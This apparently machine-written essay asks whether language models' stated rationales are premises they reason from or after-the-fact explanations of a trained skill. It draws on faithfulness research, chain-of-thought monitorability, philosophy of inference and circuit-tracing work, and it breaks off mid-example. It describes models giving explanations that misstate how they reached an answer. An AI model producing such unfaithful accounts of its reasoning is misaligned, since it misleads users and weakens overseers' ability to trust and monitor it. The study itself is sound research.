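# Whether Language Models' Stated Rationales Are Premises They Reason From or Expressions of Practical Competence

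## What a stated rationale is and how it could relate to the answer

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often give reasons with their answers. A model asked to multiply two numbers, make a diagnosis or answer a legal question may write out its working first, or it may answer and then explain. A stated rationale is any text in which a model gives steps or reasons for an answer, whether before or after it.

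People disagree about whether a stated rationale contains the premises from which the model derived its answer. The premise reading holds that it does. On the competence reading, the answer comes from a reliable trained ability that does not use the stated reasons, and a separate ability produces an explanation that fits the answer. People do both. An accountant who adds a column on paper gets the total from the figures she wrote down. Someone who recognises a friend across the street may mention the friend's walk when asked how, but may have recognised him by something else.

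The premise reading may fit some of a model's rationales but not others. Which reading is possible in a given case depends first on how language models produce text.

### Tokens, forward passes and the order of writing

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words that the program handles as numbers. One run of the network from input to next token is a forward pass. In a standard model the pass goes through a fixed number of layers, each doing arithmetic on the output of the layer below. The program then adds the new token to the end of the input and runs the network again on the longer sequence. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write this loop as

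Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

where S₀ is the user's input, M is the network and ⊕ means "append". The token sequence is the only thing that carries information from one pass to the next. (Real systems do store intermediate results to save time, but the network could recompute all of them from the tokens.) Levy and colleagues compare the model to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard, whose memory resets every ten seconds and who can add a single word before each reset. Anything she wants to keep has to go on the board.

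A chain of thought is a rationale that the model writes before the answer. The passes that produce the answer take it as input, so it can be a cause of the answer. An after-the-fact explanation cannot have caused the answer it follows, because later tokens cannot change earlier passes, but it can still affect what the model writes next. If a model starts explaining, finds a contradiction and offers a corrected answer, the explanation was a chain of thought for the corrected answer, though not for the original one.

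Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested whether the order of reasoning and answer matters. They gave LaMDA, a Google model, a few solved examples and then asked it school-level word problems. It scored much higher when the examples gave reasoning before the answer than when they gave only the answer. Putting the reasoning after the answer produced about the same score as giving only the answer. So did replacing the reasoning with a row of dots, which suggests that the extra computation from generating more text did not by itself explain the gain, at least in that model. On one-step problems, though, reasoning before the answer helped the models they tested very little or made them slightly worse.

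A rationale that could affect the answer may not do so, because the user's question stays in the sequence and the model can draw on it directly at every pass. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes to the answer: one from the prompt through the chain of thought, and one directly from the prompt. A model may even have a pre-committed answer, meaning that its activations (the numbers passed between layers) encode the answer before it writes any rationale. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) compares reasoning through a chain of thought to thinking out loud, where the spoken steps feed back into the reasoning. He adds that if a system does not reason by means of such a chain, any chain it generates will play no role in its reasoning.

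A model can do only a limited number of elementary operations in sequence, each depending on the one before, between one readable token and the next. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) puts the upper limit at 11,662 for the largest of Google's Gemma 3 models. A calculation that needs a longer sequence than a model's limit has to pass through written tokens. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025) concludes that on sufficiently hard tasks these models must use the chain of thought as working memory, but grants that other relevant reasoning may never appear in it. Many everyday questions require far fewer sequential operations than the limit.

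### One multiplication, two versions

In *Of 2 Minds*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman uses 17 × 24 to illustrate slow thinking. Most people know the answer to 2 + 2 without working it out. They also see immediately that 123 and 12,609 are implausible answers to 17 × 24, but to reach 408 they have to go through steps and hold intermediate results in mind.

A language model asked to compute 17 × 24 can first write the rationale "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, 340 + 68 = 408" and then give 408 as its answer. It can also answer "408" at once and, when the user asks how it got there, write the same rationale word for word.

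In the version with the steps first, the premise reading is that the model took 340 and 68 from its own text and added them. On the competence reading, the model could have produced 408 from the question alone. It wrote the steps because worked solutions usually include them, and the two numbers had no effect on the answer. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) makes nearly the same distinction, between chain of thought as computation and chain of thought as rationalisation.

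In the version with the instant answer, the competence reading will often be right, but a modified premise reading is still possible. The explanation did not cause the answer, but its *content* might have. The network may have computed 340 and 68 internally, added them, and reported this afterwards, as a person might work something out silently and then tell a friend. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (Satariyan, Cousin and Biau, 2026) provides evidence that a network can hold unwritten intermediate results of this sort. The researchers trained small networks to multiply four-digit numbers with no written steps. With spaces between the digits, the networks got 89% of products exactly right, against 1% without the spaces. The carried digit was encoded inside the network, and when the researchers copied that internal state from one problem into another, the carry went with it in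 up to 84% of cases for one middle column of digits. However, the paper also notes that studies of ordinary pretrained models find that they do arithmetic using heuristics tied to the size of the inputs, with no explicit carry. The best-known case of a mismatch between method and explanation, a model's account of how it added 36 and 59, is of that kind.

Even where the premise reading holds, it gives out after a step or two. Suppose the model really did add the 340 and the 68 that it had written. Where did the 68 come from? The model wrote "17 × 4 = 68" without giving any reasons for it, much as Kahneman's reader answers 2 + 2. Philosophers would say that 408 here has an inferential ground, something accepted from which the conclusion is drawn, while 68 has at best a non-inferential one, such as a reliable trained ability. (Some of them would withhold the word "inference" even from the addition,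 unless the model also took the two numbers to support the total.)

### Dependence, accuracy and support

Dependence, accuracy and support are easy to confuse when assessing a rationale. The answer depends on the rationale if changing the text would change the answer. The rationale is accurate if it describes what produced the answer. It supports the answer if accepting the stated reasons would give someone good grounds for accepting the answer.

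Ideally, the answer to all three questions is yes, but any one can be yes while the other two are no. The cases below are invented, and in each the model answers 408.

| What the model writes | How it got the answer | Dependence | Accuracy | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before answering: "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68" | It added the two numbers it had written | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| After answering: "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68" | It used heuristics that never computed 340 or 68 | No | No | Yes |
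| After answering: "I repeated the guess in your message" | It repeated the user's guess | No | Yes | No |
| Before answering: "17 × 20 = 350, 17 × 4 = 78" | It writes each intermediate number ten too high and takes ten off when reading it back | Yes | No | No |

The last row adapts an example from Levy and colleagues, who imagine a program that computes a number series correctly but writes every term with ten added. If someone changes the 350 to 360, the answer becomes 418, so the answer depends on the text. Yet a reader who takes the figures at face value would expect 428, and would be wrong about both the product and the method. Models need not do arithmetic this way for the example to show that an answer can depend on a text without depending on what the text means to a human reader. An experiment that only checks whether the answer changes cannot distinguish these two kinds of dependence.

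Researchers mostly discuss these matters in terms of faithfulness, the degree to which a stated rationale reports what actually produced the answer. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and points out that an explanation can have either without the other. Readers take a chain of thought to be the working itself, so a faithful one must be accurate and the answer must have depended on it. An explanation produced after the answer can't have influenced it, so it only has to be accurate to be faithful.

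A stated rationale can be accurate without recording everything the model computed. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, ask that a chain of thought work as an idealised causal model that names the important factors and relates them correctly. The step "17 × 4 = 68" can meet that standard without describing how the network found 68.

A rationale doesn't have to support the answer to be faithful. If a model writes "17 × 4 = 58", adds that to 340 and answers 398, its rationale is faithful even though the arithmetic is wrong. Barez and colleagues are slightly inconsistent about this. They list sound reasoning among their criteria for faithfulness and call the criteria jointly necessary, but they also say that soundness is "not a strict requirement", because the model can itself reason incorrectly. The second statement seems right, since otherwise nobody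 could faithfully report mistaken reasoning.

Researchers can't directly observe how a model reaches an answer. Instead, as the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explains, they use proxies that rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. The results can therefore differ from one task or model to another.

### How models learn to write rationales

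In pretraining, a network learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of mostly human writing, including textbooks, worked solutions and people explaining themselves, so it learns what a good explanation looks like. Shao and Cheng (2025), in *CoT is Not True Reasoning*, conclude that a chain of thought is only a constrained imitation of reasoning, and they expect it to fail on problems whose structure is new. That prediction has held up poorly. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* reports that an OpenAI reasoning model solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026. The argument was already weak, because imitation explains where the habit of writing steps came from but not what the steps do once they are in the input. Children also learn long multiplication by copying. In Shao and Cheng's own formula, the answer's probability is conditional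 on every step written so far.

In later training, developers may tune a model towards text that human raters like. For reasoning models they also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training makes rewarded outputs more likely. The reward is typically for a correct final answer. Levy and colleagues observe that when the reward depends only on the answer, the tokens before it are constrained only to be useful. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that he doubts this training gives models any incentive to write faithful chains of thought. Brown-Cohen and colleagues are less worried about legibility. They think reasoning training has so far shaped the chain of thought less than pretraining has, which keeps it close to ordinary language, but they warn that this may change as developers scale up such training.

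Some training material is rationalisation by design. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) studies a technique in which a model receives a question and a fixed answer, then writes a chain of reasoning that leads to that answer. Developers can then train other models on this reasoning. The study finds that seeing the answer tends to make the model take shortcuts in its reasoning, and that trying to suppress the answer's influence on the text makes the problem worse.

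Training a model to imitate worked solutions favours text that supports its conclusion, since most published solutions do. Rewarding it for correct answers favours text that the answer depends on, at least where the problem is too hard to solve without it. Neither method rewards the model for describing its own computation. The text may still describe that computation accurately on a hard problem, because the most useful thing to write down may be the working, but there is no reason to expect this on an easy one.

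### Trusting an answer because of its explanation

If someone deciding whether to act on an answer can check the explanation herself, its origin hardly matters. The three equations establish that 17 × 24 is 408, whatever happened inside the model. Barez and colleagues discuss a medical example in which a model reaches the right diagnosis by copying from similar cases in its training data, then explains it from textbook knowledge. Some researchers hold that the explanation is still valuable because it helps the doctor understand and verify the diagnosis.

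Often, though, the reader cannot check everything and treats a good explanation as a sign that the model attended to the right things. This inference requires the explanation to be faithful, and Barez and colleagues fear that unfaithful explanations lead readers to trust the model too much and hide systematic errors. Assuming faithfulness is common among researchers too. Barez and colleagues sorted a sample of 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025 with the help of GPT-4o, and found that 217 based a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the text reflects the model's computation, including 14 of the 35 medical papers.

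A cautious user would also check different evidence under each reading. If the 408 came from a trained skill at two-digit products, the user would check how often the model gets such products right, and a fluent explanation would add no evidence of its reliability. If it came from the written steps, those steps also help predict the model's answers to other problems. A model that really splits 24 into 20 and 4 should also be able to compute 17 × 26, and a user who spots an error in one of its steps has reason to expect a wrong answer.

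## Inference, skill and non-inferential knowledge in philosophy

Long before anyone asked the question about language models, philosophers were arguing about how to tell whether someone has drawn a conclusion from premises or exercised a skill. Their arguments are mostly about people, and they start with what it is to draw a conclusion.

### Taking premises to support a conclusion

In *What is inference?*, the philosopher Paul Boghossian (2012) gives the example of a man who wakes up and recalls that it rained last night. He knows that if it rained last night, the streets are wet, so he concludes that they are wet and chooses his shoes accordingly. The inference is quick and nearly effortless, but it is conscious and it is something he does. Boghossian labels it "System 1.5", placing it between Kahneman's fast, automatic System 1 and slow System 2. His theory covers reasoning with beliefs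 at that level and above. It excludes reasoning about what to do and unconscious processing in the brain, however sophisticated.

That restriction can look arbitrary, since some psychologists speak of unconscious inference. Markos Valaris's *What Reasoning Might Be* defends a similar restriction by comparing two mistakes. If someone draws a bad conclusion, we can call her hasty or biased. If she misreads the expression on a friend's face, her mistake is more like falling for an optical illusion, because she is unaware of the cues behind her judgement and so has no opinion about what they show.

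Everyone in the debate accepts that the belief about the rain helps to cause the belief about the streets. Boghossian (2016), in *Reasoning and Reflection*, explains why this is not enough for inference. A habitually depressive man thinks "I am having so much fun", and this regularly makes him think that there is so much suffering in the world. The first thought causes the second because of what it is about, yet he hasn't inferred anything. On Boghossian's diagnosis, this is because the man doesn't *take* his fun to support the thought about suffering; it only brings the suffering to mind. The lack of inference can't be explained by the fact that having fun is no evidence of suffering, since people often reason from bad evidence.

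The idea comes from the logician Gottlob Frege, who described inferring as making a judgement because one is aware of other truths "as providing a justification for it". Boghossian loosens this in two places, because people can infer from falsehoods and can be wrong about what justifies what. Under his taking condition, a thinker who infers must take the premises to support the conclusion and must draw the conclusion because of that. Someone who notices that her premises support a conclusion but reaches it out of habit meets only the first part of the condition. Hlobil's *Against Boghossian, Wright, and Broome on Inference* reviews the discussion that came to focus on this condition.

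Hilary Kornblith, to whom Boghossian is replying in the 2016 paper, thinks this makes reasoning far too intellectual. Kornblith describes a driver, Ben, who plans to get home by turning left on Main Street, sees construction blocking the way and changes his mind. Kornblith thinks Ben can do this without first thinking about his own beliefs and his wish to be consistent. Kornblith also cites the piping plover, a bird that feigns a broken wing to lure intruders away from its nest. If the same person walks past every day and leaves the nest alone, the plover stops performing for her, but starts again for a stranger. The bird is combining new information with old, which Kornblith counts as reasoning.

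Boghossian answers that an alarm system and the part of the brain that controls breathing also move from one informational state to another on the basis of content, but nobody praises or blames an alarm for reasoning well or badly. He says of Ben that taking can be tacit. A person who has learned the rules for operating the elevator in her building eventually presses the buttons while thinking about other things, and the rules still guide her. He admits he can't say much about what tacit guidance is. This is a gap, because without some account of it nobody can tell a tacit taking from no taking.

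His argument from the size of steps is better. Fermat's Last Theorem follows from the basic axioms of arithmetic, but no ordinary person could infer it directly from them. If someone claimed to have done so, we would doubt that she had inferred it at all, not just that she was justified. Yet we can imagine a creature built so that accepting the axioms triggers belief in the theorem. If inference requires an impression that the premises support the conclusion, it makes sense that people can only infer in steps small enough to give them that impression.

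*Inferential transitions* offers a rival account, on which inferring is fundamentally moving from one language-like mental representation to another by following a rule built into the architecture of the mind. A thinker who follows such a rule implicitly takes the premises to support the conclusion. Taking them to do so explicitly also requires a disposition to endorse the move. The account handles Ben's case because it doesn't require him to have thoughts about his thoughts. It can also exclude the depressive, provided that mere association, not a rule, connects his two thoughts. But the imaginary creature with the built-in step to Fermat's theorem seems to count as inferring it, which many people will find hard to accept. *Inference Without the Taking Condition* goes further and denies that a thinker must represent the premises as supporting the conclusion at all. On this view, she treats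 them as support only in the trivial sense that she infers from them.

### Having a reason and believing for that reason

Suppose a juror has read that the defendant's fingerprints were on the safe, and she believes he is guilty. The fingerprints give her an excellent reason to believe it, but his tattoos convinced her, and she would have voted the same way without the fingerprints. When another juror asks her why she believes it, she mentions the fingerprints, perhaps sincerely.

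Philosophers use the term "basing relation" for the connection between a belief and the reasons for which someone actually holds it. A juror might have seen fingerprint evidence that the defendant is guilty, but believe it only because of the defendant's tattoos. Most philosophers would say that her belief is unjustified, even though the fingerprints gave her a justification she could have used.

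On a causal account, a reason is someone's basis for a belief only if it helped to produce or sustain the belief. Boghossian and Kornblith both accept this much. A person's basis can change, because a reason can sustain a belief that it did not produce. If the juror later becomes ashamed of her prejudice and goes on believing only because of the fingerprints, the fingerprints become her basis, though they played no part in forming the belief. A reason that someone thinks of afterwards can therefore become a real basis from then on.

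However, one belief can cause another without being the reason for it. Suppose the fingerprint report reminds the juror of a film about a safe-cracker, and she is persuaded of the defendant's guilt because he looks like the film's villain. Her belief about the fingerprints caused her belief in his guilt through its content, but it isn't her reason for that belief. She is in the same position as the depressive, except that her first thought happens to be good evidence for her second.

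An account that requires taking the reason *as* a reason excludes this case, since the juror never treated the fingerprints as evidence. John McDowell (2018), in *Sellars and the Space of Reasons*, explains the phrase with an animal that runs from a predator. The danger is a reason to run, and the animal responds to it. But the animal can't step back from its inclination and ask whether the danger really is a reason. McDowell thinks stepping back in this way takes language, though he sees the animal's behaviour as a forerunner of the way humans respond to reasons.

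A person can be unjustified in taking something as a reason. Valaris describes Tom, who believes that certain spots on the face show that a demon has marked someone for death. Tom sees the spots on Bob and concludes that Bob will soon die. The spots are in fact a symptom of advanced disease, so they are excellent evidence. Tom has a good reason, bases his belief on it and takes it as a reason, but his belief is still unjustified because he isn't justified in taking the spots that way. Valaris uses the case against philosophers who identify taking with a mere impression that one thing supports another. Tom's impression is correct, and impressions can't be irrational, so the fault must lie in something else.

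### The regresses of Carroll and Ryle

If taking is a further belief about the premises, then it is natural to write it down next to them. Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), a comic dialogue of a few pages, follows what happens next. Achilles has a short argument from Euclid in his notebook:

- (A) Things that equal the same thing equal each other.
- (B) Two sides of this triangle equal the same thing.
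- (Z) The two sides equal each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but does not accept that Z must be true if they are, and challenges Achilles to force him, by logic, to accept Z. Achilles asks him to grant the missing link:

- (C) If A and B are true, Z must be true.

The Tortoise grants it at once and has Achilles write it down. He now accepts A, B and C. But must he accept Z? Only if Z follows from A, B and C, and that is another hypothetical statement, which he also grants once it is in the notebook:

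- (D) If A and B and C are true, Z must be true.

Achilles then adds E, the same claim about A, B, C and D. Months later, he has written down a thousand and one steps, and the Tortoise expects several million more.

Carroll draws no moral, but most readers have concluded that a rule for getting from premises to a conclusion can't work as an extra premise, because the thinker would still need a way to get from the longer list of premises to the conclusion.

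Kornblith uses a regress of this sort against the taking condition. If the thinker's belief that the premises support the conclusion plays no active part in her reasoning, it can't distinguish her from someone who has a reason but isn't moved by it. If it does play a part, she must take it too as supporting the conclusion, and so on. Wright (2012), commenting on Boghossian's original paper, discusses the regress that threatens if inference is a kind of rule-following. Boghossian agrees that treating the taking as another premise would be fatal. He proposes that it is a background condition that must hold for the premises to count as the thinker's basis for the conclusion. Elsewhere he has explored the view that taking is a tacit state of following a rule, and that this kind of rule-following can't be analyzed further.

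Valaris doubts that this helps. The rule would have to be something like "if you may believe *p*, and may believe that if *p* then *q*, then you may believe *q*". That rule is about beliefs, but someone who reasons that Socrates is mortal is thinking about Socrates. To get from the rule to a conclusion about him, she would have to apply it to her own case, and that application is itself an inference of the form the rule was supposed to explain. Valaris would drop rules and treat reasoning as ruling out ways the world might be. Boghossian can reply that she follows the rule without making a further inference to apply it. This reply stops the regress, but it means that her reasoning rests on something she can simply do.

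The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle drew that conclusion from Carroll in 1946. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* describes his example of a student who understands an argument's premises and its conclusion but doesn't see that the conclusion follows. The teacher tells him that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The student accepts this too, and still doesn't see it. Learning more truths won't help, because he lacks the ability to *use* them. "Knowing a rule is knowing how", Ryle wrote. Knowing *that* is knowledge of facts, such as that Ithaca is in New York State, while knowing *how* is what a swimmer or a pianist has. For Ryle, being able to reason is also a kind of knowing how.

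In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Ryle extended the argument to everything people do intelligently. One standard reconstruction in the encyclopedia goes like this:

1. Anyone who does something uses her knowledge of how to do it.
2. That knowledge consists in knowing some proposition.
3. To use her knowledge of a proposition, she has to contemplate it.
4. Contemplating a proposition is also something she does, so she must know how to do that, and the argument returns to the first step.

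She would have to contemplate infinitely many propositions before she could do anything. Ryle blamed the second assumption, which philosophers now call intellectualism.

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in 2001 that the first assumption holds only for intentional actions. A clown who tumbles on purpose uses knowledge of how to tumble, but a clumsy man who tumbles by accident doesn't. Contemplating a proposition need not be intentional either. A driver who brakes at a red light uses her knowledge that the light is red without setting out to contemplate that proposition, so the regress doesn't begin. The third assumption is also doubtful. Carl Ginet had pointed out in 1975 that someone leaving a room turns the knob and pushes without formulating the thought that this will open the door.

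Stanley and Williamson held that to know how to swim is to know, of some way of swimming, that it is a way to swim. But suppose an instructor points at a swimmer and truly says, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The pupil may believe her and still sink. Intellectualists usually answer that the pupil knows the right proposition under the wrong "mode of presentation", because he grasps it as an onlooker would, while a swimmer grasps it practically. Critics find this obscure, and one of them, John Koethe, suspects that it presupposes knowing how. Carlotta Pavese tries to clarify it by comparing a practical grasp of a task to a computer program, which breaks the task down into operations that the system can already carry out. But then grasping the proposition practically requires an ability, and it's unclear how much of this Ryle would have objected to.

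The debate continues. Brian Weatherson revived the regress in 2017 by asking about performances that are intelligent without being intentional, such as remembering to check the blind spot when reversing a car. A driver may also know several useful maxims and apply the right one, and choosing well among them again looks like knowing how. Stanley argues that if using knowledge always takes a further skill, Ryle faces a regress of his own. Small (2017), in *Ryle on the Explanatory Role of Knowledge How*, thinks much of this misses Ryle's target, the idea that behaviour is intelligent only because something intelligent in the mind causes it. Replacing an inner proposition with another kind of inner state would not remove that idea. Brandt (2025), in *Ryle vs. intellectualism*, finds the contrast between the two sides less clear than people assume, and blames Stanley and Williamson for never giving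 a clear account of what knowing how is.

Whether skill is a kind of propositional knowledge matters less for telling premises from skills than one might expect. Both sides can accept Ginet's point that people act on knowledge without consulting it. Even if Stanley and Williamson are right that a swimmer's skill consists in knowing a proposition, she does not infer her next stroke from it. So finding information in a skill doesn't show that the skilled person used it as a premise.

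### Knowledge that nobody inferred

The man in the rain example remembered that it had rained rather than inferring it. Other premises come from looking. In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars asks what makes a report such as "This is green" an expression of knowledge if the speaker didn't derive it from anything.

Sellars sets two conditions for an observation report to express knowledge. First, the report must have authority, which means that when a speaker says "This is green" in standard conditions, other people can infer that something green is there. A well-made instrument could meet that condition, so Sellars adds that the speaker must herself recognise this authority. She has to know that her reports of this kind are reliable signs of green things, and know roughly which conditions are standard. For Sellars, to call a state knowledge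 is to place it "in the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say and can be asked to.

This seems to lead to another regress. She can only have learned that her colour reports are reliable from earlier observations, and if those were knowledge, she must already have known that she was reliable. Sellars answers that she must now know that on various past occasions she said "green" when something green was there, but she need not have known it at the time. As a child she may only have had a trained habit of saying the word, and she can now use her memories of those episodes as evidence.

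The answer depends on Sellars's claim that knowledge can presuppose other knowledge without having been inferred from it. To know by looking that a tie is green, a person must know something about lighting, but she doesn't use that knowledge as a premise each time she looks at a tie.

Robert Brandom, in *The Centrality of Sellars’ Two-Ply Account of Observation*, divides the observer's ability into two parts. Suppose someone trains a parrot to say "That's red" when it sees something red, in just the circumstances in which a person would. The parrot and the person share what Brandom calls a reliable differential responsive disposition, a dependable tendency to respond to one kind of thing differently from others. Iron has one too, since it rusts in some surroundings and not in others. But only the person makes a claim, because only she grasps what follows from saying "That's red". She treats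 "red" as implying "coloured", as following from "scarlet" and as incompatible with "green".

Brandom uses "non-inferential" to describe only how a report comes about, as when a person sees something and says so. But the report means something only because she can use it as a premise and defend it as a conclusion. On this view, nobody could have a language that consisted entirely of observation reports.

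Brandom retells Sellars's story about John, who works in a tie shop. John can tell green ties from blue ones until the shop installs electric lights, and then ties he calls green indoors turn out to be blue outside. He learns to say "It looks green" instead. He is still inclined to call the tie green, but because of what he knows about the lights, he no longer commits himself to that claim. Yet when he goes outside and says "It's blue", he isn't inferring the colour from facts about daylight.

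Sellars and Brandom disagree about whether an observer must know that she is reliable. According to McDowell, Brandom fears that this requirement would turn every observation into an inference: "I'm inclined to say that this is red; I'm reliable about such things; so it is red." Brandom therefore allows her to cite her reliability only after the fact, and he doesn't require even that, as long as someone else who tracks her record can make the inference for her.

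McDowell thinks that Brandom has overlooked a kind of rational support. A person challenged about a colour can say that the light is good, or that she can tell a green thing when she sees one. She can say this at the time, and it supports her claim, but she did not infer the colour from the fact that the light was good. Brandom assumes that all rational support runs from premise to conclusion, and McDowell sees no reason to grant this. McDowell's is surely the better reading of Sellars, because Sellars explicitly separates presupposing from inferring. Whether a person needs any view of her own reliability to know something is a further question, and a well-known example seems to show that she doesn't.

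### The chicken-sexers

As philosophers tell it, expert chicken sexers sort newly hatched chicks into male and female almost without error but have no idea how they do it. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) explains that philosophers, including Brandom, took an interest because this looks like knowledge without any rational justification. Some real sexers do describe their work this way, including one Horsey quotes as saying of a bird, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel".

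Chick sexing exists because egg producers don't want to feed males. Until the 1920s, they had to wait several weeks for visible differences to appear. Then people in Japan found a way to tell the sexes apart on the first day. Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, investigated what the experts were seeing. The sexer squeezes the chick's rear opening outwards to expose a bump about the size of a pinhead, called the bead, looks at it for about half a second and drops the chick into a tray. Professionals sort about a thousand chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy.

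The researchers interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed some 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asked him to circle the critical area in a set of published pictures. They compared the circled areas and found that the bead bulged outwards in males and was flat or hollow in females. Some sexers already described males as "round" and females as "pointy". Carlson agreed with the researchers' sketch of the difference.

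They then tested whether this one difference was enough. Thirty-six people with no experience judged 18 pictures and averaged 60.5% correct, where guessing would give 50%. Half of them then spent about a minute reading a page of instructions on where to look and what shape to look for, and their accuracy rose to 84%. The others tried again without instructions and did slightly worse than before. Five professionals scored 72% on the same pictures.

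The pictures were a poor test of whether a minute of reading beats decades of practice, because they came from articles about rare and difficult types, and a sexer holding a live chick can vary the pressure to see the bead better. The professionals never missed the most common types. When the researchers weighted the pictures by how often each type occurs, the professionals' expected score rose to 84%, against 90% for the instructed novices. The pattern of mistakes is more informative than the scores. Before the instructions, how hard novices found a picture was only weakly correlated with how hard the professionals found it (.21). Afterwards, both groups found largely the same pictures hard (.82). That correlation was higher than the one the researchers found when they split the five professionals into two groups and compared them.

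So the real sexers used a cue that can be put into words, and several had partly done so themselves. That undermines the picture of a mysterious power that nobody can describe, but it doesn't show that the sexers were inferring, because a rule can predict a person's judgements, including her mistakes, without her reasoning from it. The sexers said both that they looked for the bead and that they matched each chick to one of many "types" they had learned. Biederman and Shiffrar suspect that matching takes over in the rare cases where the shape is unclear. Horsey argues that recognition which feels like taking in a whole at a glance generally works from separate features outside awareness. For example, readers asked whether a word on a screen names a flower will often say yes to "rows" because it sounds like "rose", which shows that they convert letters to sounds without noticing.

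The sexers are also a poor counterexample to Sellars, because they knew how reliable they were. In the 1960s one hatchery paid a cent for each correct bird and charged 35 cents for each mistake, and the hatcheries kept careful records. A sexer who couldn't say what she had seen in a particular chick could still say truthfully that she was right 99 times in 100, which is the sort of support McDowell describes. Philosophers have to go back to an invented case to find an expert who knows without any view of her own reliability.

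### Tests for telling a premise from a skill

Suppose a novice and an experienced chick sexer look at the same chick, and both say "Male. The bead is round." The novice is reasoning from a rule he has just learned. The experienced sexer may simply have seen that the chick was male, and then mentioned the feature that males usually have. How could anyone tell whether he inferred the sex from the bead?

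One could remove the reason by telling both of them that bead shape means nothing in this breed. If roundness was the novice's only premise, she should withdraw her verdict. If the veteran remains just as confident, roundness wasn't her basis, or at least not all of it, since a person with two sufficient reasons will keep her conclusion when she loses one, even if she had been relying on both. A change of mind doesn't prove that the verdict was inferred from roundness, because the depressive would also stop thinking about suffering if he stopped having fun.

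A premise should work wherever it comes from. If a colleague phones and reports that the bead is round, the novice can answer "male" without seeing the chick, because she needs only the information. Someone relying on a visual skill has to see the chick. But the veteran can probably answer correctly by phone too, because she has picked up the rule over the years. That would show that she can infer the sex from roundness, but not that she did so when she looked at the chick.

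One test based on the taking condition is to ask each of them to deny the connection. Hlobil rejects that condition, but he thinks any account of inference has to explain why it is odd to say things like "The bead is round, so it's male, but a round bead is no sign of a male." This is as odd as G. E. Moore's example, "It's raining, but I don't believe it". Someone who is drawing the inference can't comfortably add the last part, but the veteran can sensibly say "It's male, though I couldn't tell you what the bead has to do with it." The test relies on what people are willing to assert together, so someone who had merely learned to avoid odd-sounding combinations would pass it without inferring anything.

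Boghossian's point about the size of steps also applies to reasons that are too weak for the conclusion. The novices were told that males usually, but not always, have a larger bead. If a sexer who is right 99% of the time says she goes by size, her stated reason can't account for her success, and much of her accuracy must come from something she hasn't mentioned.

When challenged, the novice will repeat the rule. The veteran may say that she can tell a male when she sees one, and point to the hatchery's records. That is a proper defence of a skilled judgement, but it does not describe how she reached the judgement. Both women know that a male chick will never lay eggs, which a parrot trained to say "male" would not know. Brandom's requirement therefore distinguishes the two women from the parrot but not from each other.

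All these tests apply to single steps. The novice runs out of premises as quickly as in the 17 × 24 example, since she simply sees that the bead is round. As the Tortoise's notebook shows, no further premise could get her from "round" to "male" if she didn't already know how to make that inference.

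## Comparing a model's explanation with its internal computation

Nobody could look inside the veteran chick sexer to find out whether she had used the bead, but researchers can record every number a language model computes while producing an answer. In principle, they can check the model's explanation against that record. In practice this is difficult, because a model performs billions of computations for every word and none of them is labeled. The most detailed attempt to interpret them comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In March 2025 its researchers published traces of how Claude 3.5 Haiku had answered a set of short prompts. In a few cases they compared the trace with what the model wrote about how it reached its answer.

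### Attribution graphs

A model's artificial neurons are hard to interpret because a single neuron usually responds to several unrelated things. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore trained a second network to reproduce what the neurons do, using a much larger number of mostly inactive units, which they call features. The largest set for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a typical token. To identify what a feature responds to, someone reads the passages of text that activate it and gives it a label, such as "basketball" or "number ending in 6".

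An attribution graph is a diagram of the features that mattered for one answer to one prompt. An arrow, or edge, from feature A to feature B shows how much A contributed to activating B. The size of the edge is A's activation multiplied by a weight, and B's total input is the sum of the edges that lead into it. A raw graph can have millions of edges, so the researchers delete those with little influence on the answer and manually group features with similar roles.

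The graph describes the substitute network, which might reach the same answer in a different way, so the researchers check it by intervening on the real model. If the graph shows that feature A activates feature B and B promotes the answer, then suppressing A in the real model should weaken B and make the answer less likely, while features on other paths stay the same. This is like telling the chick sexer that bead shape means nothing in this breed, except that the experimenter removes the reason from the computation directly and doesn't rely on anyone being willing to give it up.

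### Adding 36 and 59

Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=" with 95, without writing any steps. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, describe two paths that run side by side and then meet:

1. One path estimates the size of the sum. Features for numbers of roughly the right size feed a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, and this activates a feature for sums near 92.
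2. The other path finds the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 feed a feature for that combination, and this activates a feature for sums ending in 5.
3. The results combine. Among numbers that end in 5, the closest to 92 is 95, since 85 is seven away and 105 is thirteen away.

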